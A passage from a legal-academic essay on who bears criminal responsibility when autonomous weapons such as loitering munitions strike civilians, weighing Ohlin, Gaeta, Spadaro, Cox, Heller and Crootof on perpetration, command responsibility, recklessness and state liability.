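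Ohlin was among the theory's critics. In *Joint Intentions to Commit International Crimes* (2011), he called it "the new darling of the professoriate" and questioned whether control is the most important criterion for collective crimes. He thought that courts had used control to avoid dealing with offenders' states of mind, and that a shared intention that the group commit the crime binds the members of a criminal gang. With Elies van Sliedregt and Thomas Weigend, he wrote *Assessing the Control-Theory* (2013), which treats the acquittal of Ngudjolo as a sign that the theory is in trouble and invites the ICC's appeals judges to reconsider or improve it. The article discusses an objection by the ICC judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, who held that controlling an abstract organisation is fundamentally different from influencing a person, and that the theory dehumanises the relationship between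 the leader and the killer.

If the machine is an agent, Ohlin needs something like Roxin's theory of control, which he had spent several years criticising. His own alternative depends on shared intention, and an officer cannot share an intention with a munition as two gangsters can with each other, even if it is useful for an enemy soldier to ascribe intentions to the munition. Van den Wyngaert's objection that the control theory dehumanises relationships has less force here, because one party is a robot. But Roxin's man behind the desk had control because he could count on getting what he intended, and a commander lacks that assurance when the weapon picks a target she did not want.

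### The strike on the market

Loitering munitions are a realistic test case. Gaeta (2024) writes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that armies first used them to hunt radar systems within a limited time and area. Some can now search for other objects, including ones that are not military by nature. Some are designed for use against people and can operate in densely populated areas.

In a hypothetical case, a colonel sends twelve of these munitions to circle over an enemy-held town with instructions to destroy military vehicles. Three of them dive into a market and kill thirty people.

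On Gaeta's account, the colonel performed the attack. Her essay is about the forbidden act, not the mental element. She argues that the user of an AWS, whether the operator or the commander who decides to use it, always performs the act of attacking. This holds even in what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", where a system failure causes the weapon to strike something the operator did not mean to hit. Gaeta starts from the premise that modern criminal law rests on human action and volition. Modern courts no longer put animals on trial, as courts in medieval and early modern Europe did, and even the criminal liability of corporations ultimately depends on what human beings did and wanted.

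Gaeta reaches much the same result as Ohlin with a shorter argument. If the user always performs the attack, the machine is never more than the means, and there is no need to ask what would follow if it were an agent. The article *AI and the Future of IR* similarly treats today's armed sentries and chatbots as the tools of the people and states that use them. Ohlin's longer argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on Gaeta's premise that the user always performs the attack. If a defence lawyer insisted that the munitions "decided" to hit the market, the colonel could still be guilty on Ohlin's argument, even if the lawyer were right about the machine.

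Learning software complicates the comparison with a gun, because neither the programmer nor the user can fully predict how it will carry out its task. Gaeta notes that a highly unpredictable AWS might count as an indiscriminate weapon, which IHL prohibits. She also cites William Boothby's point that a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians would not be indiscriminate by nature if it were intended for use only where and when no civilians are present. The colonel's decision to send the munitions over a town therefore matters a great deal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise accuses critics of AWS of misunderstanding the rule against attacking civilians, which governs what combatants do. These arguments favour treating the machine as an instrument and looking at how the human used it.

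Spadaro is less sure that the human can always be to blame. She argues that people can be blamed only for wrongful acts they could have avoided, and concludes that an operator is not responsible if she could not intervene to stop the weapon, or if its software made its behaviour inexplicable to her. That seems too generous, because a gunner cannot recall a shell and we still blame him for firing it at a school. The colonel could have avoided the deaths by keeping the munitions on the ground. She might be excused because she had no reason to expect such a strike, but that excuse concerns her state of mind at the launch rather than her powerlessness afterwards.

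Suppose that the prosecutor charges the colonel with committing the crime through the munitions. Article 25 refers to committing a crime through another person, and a loitering munition is not a person. Article 22 of the same treaty forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that this ban also covers forms of liability. They would probably win on the present text, so Ohlin's argument from agency does not describe the law that the ICC now applies.

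But the colonel gains little by showing that the munitions are not persons, because the prosecutor can instead charge her with committing the crime herself. The only difficult case is a machine with too much agency to be a tool and too little to be a person, and the law already deals with something similar. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour has attacked the neighbour, even though the dog has aims of its own and might not have obeyed. The law needs no special doctrine to reach that result. If a court treats machines the same way, the wording of Article 25 affects how the conviction is labelled but not whether there is one.

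### Superior responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains a separate doctrine, superior (or command) responsibility, which makes a superior liable for an omission. The prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over subordinates, that she knew or (if she is a military commander) should have known of their crimes, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. The international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have suggested that the subordinate could be an autonomous weapon system. Its commander can withdraw, replace or confine it to an area, much as she can with troops. In their view, it is enough that the machine performs the forbidden act, such as targeting civilians, even though no moral agent is to blame for it.

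Spadaro gives strong reasons for rejecting the idea that a machine can be a subordinate. Commanders can withdraw and replace any weapon, so having that power over a machine does not make it a subordinate. The ICC's indicators of effective control include the power to promote and discipline, which makes sense only for people. Article 28 also requires superiors to repress crimes or refer them for prosecution, neither of which a commander could do when the offender is a machine. Finally, a superior is guilty only if a subordinate has committed a complete crime, including its mental element, which a machine cannot form. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the machine to a subordinate who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind.

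Under this doctrine, the colonel is not responsible as the superior of her munitions, and the general above her can be responsible only if she herself committed a war crime. Both can escape liability if the weapon's autonomy keeps the colonel from having the required state of mind, because there is then no crime for the general to have prevented. Spadaro points out that after the first disaster both officers are on notice, and that the general might have to ground the system until engineers have corrected it. If he lets the colonel launch it again unaltered and her second attack is a war crime, he can be liable for that crime.

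This mostly doesn't affect Ohlin's argument, because he says that the commander perpetrates the crime, not that she fails to control a criminal subordinate. Spadaro also distinguishes superior responsibility from indirect perpetration. When someone commits a crime through an innocent agent, the guilty mind is that person's, so it doesn't matter that a machine has none. Ohlin had his own reasons for not relying on command responsibility. In *MJIL Symposium* (2012), a reply to the legal scholar Darryl Robinson, he called its case law "contradictory, confusing, and full of conclusory statements".

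Spadaro's argument does matter when a commander fails to act. Ohlin describes the Nuremberg defendants as responsible for "allowing" a machine to commit crimes, which sounds like an omission. An officer who never launched the munitions, but learned of the market and did nothing to stop the next flight, allowed the attack in this sense, but it would be a stretch to say that he committed it through the machine. The natural charge against him is superior responsibility, which requires a guilty human subordinate.

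### Programmers

The programmers who wrote the targeting software may have done more than the colonel to determine what the munitions would hit, but Gaeta doubts that they can commit war crimes. A war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be connected to it (lawyers call this connection a "nexus"), and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind. Gaeta mentions one possible solution, which she presents as a hypothesis that still needs work. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. If that duty also applied to the individuals who develop or acquire weapons, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible.

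Gaeta reports that Marta Bo, another international lawyer, takes the contrary view. Programmers partly decide how the algorithm incorporates the rules of IHL and how the weapon may behave once activated. Bo treats this as a significant form of control that continues while the army uses the weapon. In her view, programmers could therefore be responsible for war crimes if they were able to understand and foresee the risk that the technology would be used to commit them.

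Bo seems right about control, but control does not establish the missing connection with a war. Gaeta's reason is also limited, because she describes only what programmers usually do. An engineer who retrains the munitions every week during a war, using footage from the latest strikes, is working in wartime and knows about the conflict.

Such an engineer might fit Article 25 better than the colonel does. Suppose he secretly alters the software so that it treats market stalls as military vehicles, and the colonel launches the munitions in good faith. The engineer has then literally used "another person", since the colonel is his innocent agent, like the nurse with the syringe. A prosecutor could call the engineer a perpetrator without having to decide whether machines are agents.

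### How large the gap is

The philosopher Andreas Matthias first drew attention to the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that machines that learn from their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes, some of which will not be the fault of their makers or users. Society must therefore, he concluded, either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines. Ohlin and Gaeta partly answer him by identifying someone who carried out the attack, but they do not show that this person is always blameworthy. Crootof thinks it would be unjust to punish commanders for machine behaviour they could not predict, and Ohlin's own principle that liability must match culpability supports the same conclusion.

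Some harms may be tolerable even when there is no culprit. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections based on the weapons not being human and argues that the accountability gap is overstated. In a later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he argues that rejecting these weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers is ethically problematic. A comparison with pilots also supports his view of accountability, since they too kill civilians through honest mistakes that are not crimes. War has always included such deaths, and few people conclude that armies should stop using pilots.

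The comparison is less reassuring when many weapons run the same software. Gaeta quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that a flaw in one system will probably exist in every identical system, so a fleet could attack many wrong targets at once. Pilots rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. If all twelve of the colonel's munitions share a flaw and she launches them together, she may discover it too late to save anyone. Launching them one at a time would let her stop after the first wrong strike, and if she continued, she would find it much harder to describe later ones as honest mistakes.

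## When the commander only took a risk

An officer who keeps launching munitions after one has struck a market may not want to hit civilians, but she knows that the next one might. At the end of "The Combatant's Stance", Ohlin concedes that international criminal law is badly equipped to deal with her. He expects many cases to depend on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm, and he says the law has struggled to develop a coherent theory or a workable practice for prosecuting it. This is a large exception to his argument, because armies rarely buy autonomous weapons to kill civilians but always know that the weapons sometimes make mistakes.

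### Five states of mind

The colonel in the earlier example sent munitions after military vehicles, but they hit a market. Her guilt can change with her state of mind, even if all the other facts stay the same.

- She acts with purpose if she launches the munitions because she wants them to kill the shoppers.
- She acts with knowledge if she wants only the vehicles, but tests have shown that the munitions almost always mistake the metal roofs of market stalls for trucks, so she is practically certain that they will strike the market.
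- She acts with *dolus eventualis*, a category from civil-law systems such as Germany's, if the tests show that the mistake sometimes happens and she accepts that it may happen today.
- She is reckless if she has read the same tests and knows that the risk is serious and unjustified, but launches anyway, trusting to luck.
- She is negligent if she never opened the test report, which a careful officer would have read.

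Lawyers disagree about which of these mental states count as intent. In a 2012 Opinio Juris post, *Targeting and the Concept of "Intent"*, Ohlin explains that the word can cover both wanting a result and being practically certain of it, which is why the American Model Penal Code replaced it with "purpose" and "knowledge". Civil lawyers commonly treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent too. This baffles American lawyers, who either equate dolus eventualis with recklessness, which is not intent, or have no equivalent for it. German courts distinguish a person who accepts a possible harm from one who trusts that it won't happen, and treat the second as merely negligent. A prosecutor would rarely have evidence of whether a colonel accepted the risk or trusted to luck, because he would have read the same report and given the same order in either case.

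### The Rome Statute and the Kunduz hospital

The closest precedent for the market is the October 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which an American gunship killed 42 people. No autonomous weapon was involved. In *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), a post on Opinio Juris, Ohlin went through the Pentagon's account of the errors. The gunship had taken evasive action under fire, and its targeting system then pointed to an empty field. The crew searched by eye and picked the hospital instead of the building insurgents were using. Headquarters failed to check the coordinates against its list of protected sites. The military disciplined sixteen people administratively and brought no criminal charges.

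The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under the Elements of Crimes, a companion document, prosecutors must prove that the perpetrator directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that he intended them to be. Article 30 of the Statute sets the default mental element. A person intends his conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events"; being aware that it might occur is not enough. He must also know of any circumstance that the crime includes.

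Ohlin concluded that Kunduz was not a Rome Statute case because the crew did not know they were firing at civilians. Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, agreed in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020), and also relied on Article 32, which deals with mistakes of fact. Heller, in *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack* (2016), accepted that nobody had acted with knowledge, but thought the crew might well have been reckless. By the same reasoning, the colonel is guilty of this crime if she wanted the shoppers dead, but not if she was reckless or negligent or merely accepted the risk.

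The colonel who was practically certain is harder to classify. Heller reads the crime as requiring that the attacker mean to attack a particular group of people while knowing that they are civilians, and Ohlin agreed that the crime must still require some element of purpose. On that reading she has a defence, because she meant to attack trucks. The defence is unattractive because her own munitions selected the stalls and dived at them, as she had known they would, so the shoppers were not bystanders caught in a blast meant for something else.

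### Disproportionate attacks

The colonel may still be guilty of a separate crime. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the anticipated military advantage. If she is practically certain that destroying two trucks will kill thirty civilians, a prosecutor could argue that she has committed this crime even though she never wanted to hit the market.

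But the crime depends on what she expected, not on what happened. Cox explains this with a kind of equation. If the attacker expects no civilian harm, one side is zero, and any military advantage outweighs it. Someone who honestly mistakes a hospital for an enemy headquarters therefore commits neither crime, however many people die. The underlying rule of IHL is more demanding, because it prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. A colonel who knows of a serious risk might break that rule without committing the crime, which requires knowledge that the harm will occur.

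The distinction between "might" and "will" is harder to apply when many weapons are launched. Suppose that each munition has a 2% chance of choosing a market stall and that the errors are independent. If a commander launches twelve, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about one in five. If her army launches 300 over a campaign, it is more than 99%. Somebody at headquarters could be practically certain that the campaign will include an attack on civilians, although no officer is certain about any single launch. A court would probably assess each launch separately, since every air force knows that a long bombing campaign will include some mistakes, and nobody calls the whole campaign an intentional attack on civilians.

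### The Yugoslavia tribunal's looser test

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo. The First Additional Protocol prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack, and the judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Under this test the colonel who accepted the risk would be guilty, and the one who trusted to luck might be, depending on what recklessness means. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, quoted in Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), describes a person who "accepts the possibility of it happening", which sounds more like dolus eventualis.

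The looser test has less legal authority behind it than its popularity suggests. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, finds that most of that authority traces back to the ICRC. In its study of customary law, the ICRC says that case law treats recklessness as sufficient for war crimes, but it cites only one judgment, about a prison camp. The Galić judges relied on the ICRC. Cox considers the Galić line "irreparably flawed" and concludes that recklessness suffices only under specific, limited conditions.

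The legal scholar Adil Haque defended the tribunal in the discussion beneath Ohlin's post. He noted that the protocol has 174 member states and asked whether any of them had publicly rejected the tribunal's reading. Another participant asked whether any court martial had convicted a soldier of this war crime on the basis of recklessness. Haque answered that states may charge such killings as murder or manslaughter under their own law, as Britain and the United States do. That is a fair explanation, but it means his main evidence that states accept the rule is their silence.

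### Why Ohlin wants a new crime

Ohlin had attacked the looser test three years earlier, in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013). In the abstract, he complains that prosecutors, judges and scholars have used dolus eventualis to redefine what it means to target civilians intentionally. He notes that the framers of the Rome Statute excluded dolus eventualis and that the negotiators of the First Additional Protocol never considered it. His main objection is that it would erase the line between distinction, the rule against targeting civilians, and proportionality, the rule that limits collateral damage.

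Ohlin later gave an example in which ten important enemy fighters are in an apartment with one civilian, and the only available way to attack them will almost certainly kill her too. Suppose that her death would not be disproportionate, so IHL permits the attack. If recklessness is enough for intent, then practical certainty is more than enough, and the attackers have intentionally attacked a civilian. A court would never reach the question of proportionality. Ohlin thinks this would also undermine the doctrine of double effect, the moral principle that people may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect even when they may not aim at it. In his view, that principle separates a soldier who foresees civilian deaths from a terrorist who seeks them. In the 2012 post he added that criminal law is usually narrower than the law of war, and that it would be odd to convict someone who had not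 broken the law of war.

Haque sensibly replied that recklessness could apply only to the question of who the target is. An attacker would be guilty if he directed an attack at people who were civilians while disregarding a grave risk that they were. The attackers in the apartment case direct their fire at the fighters, so they would not be guilty. Ohlin conceded that this scheme is coherent and seems to avoid the problem. But he and Haque both denied that the Rome Statute contains such a crime, and Ohlin worried that courts would not keep the wider notion of intent within those limits.

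Ohlin instead proposes that states create a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians, explicitly using the word "recklessly". He thinks a separate crime would mark the moral difference between killing civilians deliberately and killing them by taking a bad risk. He also thinks a prosecutor could make a plausible case under it against those responsible for the Kunduz attack. Cox denies that the attack was reckless in any sense.

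So the weakness that Ohlin admits in 2016 comes partly from his own position, because he had rejected the reading of existing law that would most easily convict a reckless commander of attacking civilians. His claim that commanders can be guilty of perpetrating war crimes through an AWS is therefore narrower than it sounds. It identifies the colonel as the person who carried out the attack, which a prosecutor would also need to show under the new crime. But until states create that crime, she can have perpetrated the attack and still not be guilty of a war crime before the ICC.

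The new crime would also need careful wording. Unlike the crew at Kunduz, who chose a building and were wrong about who was inside, the colonel did not choose what to strike and may never have seen the market. The drafters would have to criminalise launching a weapon while disregarding a serious risk that it will select civilians as targets, and judges would then have to decide which risks are unjustified. Launching the munitions might be the careful choice if they make fewer mistakes than the infantry who would otherwise have to clear the town.

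### Staying ignorant

A crime of recklessness gives commanders a reason not to learn about risks. Kwik (2026), in *I Plead Ignorance*, argues that modern AI makes it easier to stay ignorant, because its behaviour is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users can remain unaware of the danger to civilians even after a first incident. He illustrates the argument with targeting scenarios and models how a user's mental state changes once she has notice of an incident and either investigates or does not. Users therefore have a perverse incentive to neglect their duties to monitor the weapon and study what it did, since they can avoid criminal liability by doing so.

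For example, if the colonel orders an inquiry into what happened at the market, she may learn that the software confuses metal roofs with trucks, and launching again over a similar town would then be reckless. If she doesn't, she knows only that something once went wrong. When the munitions later hit a row of school buses, she can say that nobody had warned her about buses. Spadaro's point that a first disaster puts officers on notice is therefore too optimistic, because officers can know that an accident happened without knowing what caused it.

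Ohlin's new crime would only partly solve this problem. An officer who avoids a report because she suspects what is in it is already somewhat aware of the risk, and a court could reasonably call her reckless, but an officer who is merely incurious is negligent, and the crime would not cover her. A reader of Ohlin's post suggested punishing reckless failure to do everything feasible to verify a target. Haque thought this would cover much of the same conduct, but worried that it might apply even when the attack never went ahead or the people at risk were not civilians. The suggestion seems better for autonomous weapons than he allowed, because the colonel's worst decisions may concern what she checked before the launch.

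Any of these rules would depend on records that the army controls. Lawyers could argue about Kunduz in such detail because the Pentagon published its investigation. On 28 February 2026 American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, reported that four and a half months later the Pentagon had issued no official statement. Outsiders can't judge whether anyone was reckless without knowing what those involved had been told.

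### Treating the software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt existing doctrines instead of waiting for a new crime. Their case study is Gaza, where the Israeli army used Lavender and Gospel, systems that recommend targets for people to approve. These are not autonomous weapons as defined here, but they may be closer to ordinary military practice. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that many states prefer to combine people with machines this way. Scharf and Bazzy warn that human approval can become a formality, because people under time pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendations.

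They reject strict liability, which would require no proof of a guilty mind. They would instead treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that superior responsibility covers the people in charge of them, including developers and procurement officers as well as commanders. They would also treat the systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

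If judges accepted the first idea, Ohlin's gap would narrow considerably. Because superior responsibility extends to what a commander should have known, even the colonel who never opened the report might be guilty. But Spadaro's objections to treating a weapon as a subordinate also apply to a digital subordinate.

The accessory proposal comes closer to what is wrong with the colonel's conduct, because she knowingly relied on a system that made an unlawful attack more likely. But that is very nearly recklessness. Judges who adopted the proposal would be using accessory liability to introduce the mental state that Article 30 leaves out, and defence lawyers would object that only states can amend the treaty. Ohlin's new crime would cover her conduct explicitly. It would also make her a perpetrator, which fits what she did better than treating her as an accessory to a piece of software.

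### Making the state pay

The international lawyer Carrie McDougall argued in 2019 that international criminal law will not settle the matter. She seems right about accidents for which nobody deserves punishment, but that is no reason to leave reckless officers unpunished.

In *War Torts*, Crootof concentrates on those accidents. She imagines an autonomous weapon at sea that is meant to attack enemy warships but sinks a cruise ship. She argues that such weapons are inherently unpredictable and will inevitably do things that look like war crimes without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She would not punish anyone for such accidents, so she proposes making states strictly liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL for which the state is responsible. Her model is the tort law that developed during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many strangers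 whom nobody had meant to hurt. Tort law can make people pay for the damage done by a dangerous but useful activity without banning it.

Crootof proposes compensation instead of punishment for cases in which no one has committed a crime. She assumes that these are pure accidents, because she considers a reckless commander already guilty of a war crime. She cites the ICRC commentary and the prison-camp judgment, the kind of authority that Cox disputes. If Ohlin and Cox are right about the law, some reckless launches are not crimes either, and her remedy would have to cover more cases than she expected.

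State liability would also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant that Kwik describes, at least for governments. A state that pays for every wrong strike, whatever its officers knew, saves money by finding out why the strikes happen. The colonel pays nothing, so she would still have a reason to stay ignorant unless her superiors disciplined her for it. States would also have to agree to the scheme first. Crootof acknowledges that they have apparently had little interest in creating effective international tort regimes, and they have not written Ohlin's crime of recklessness into the Rome Statute either.
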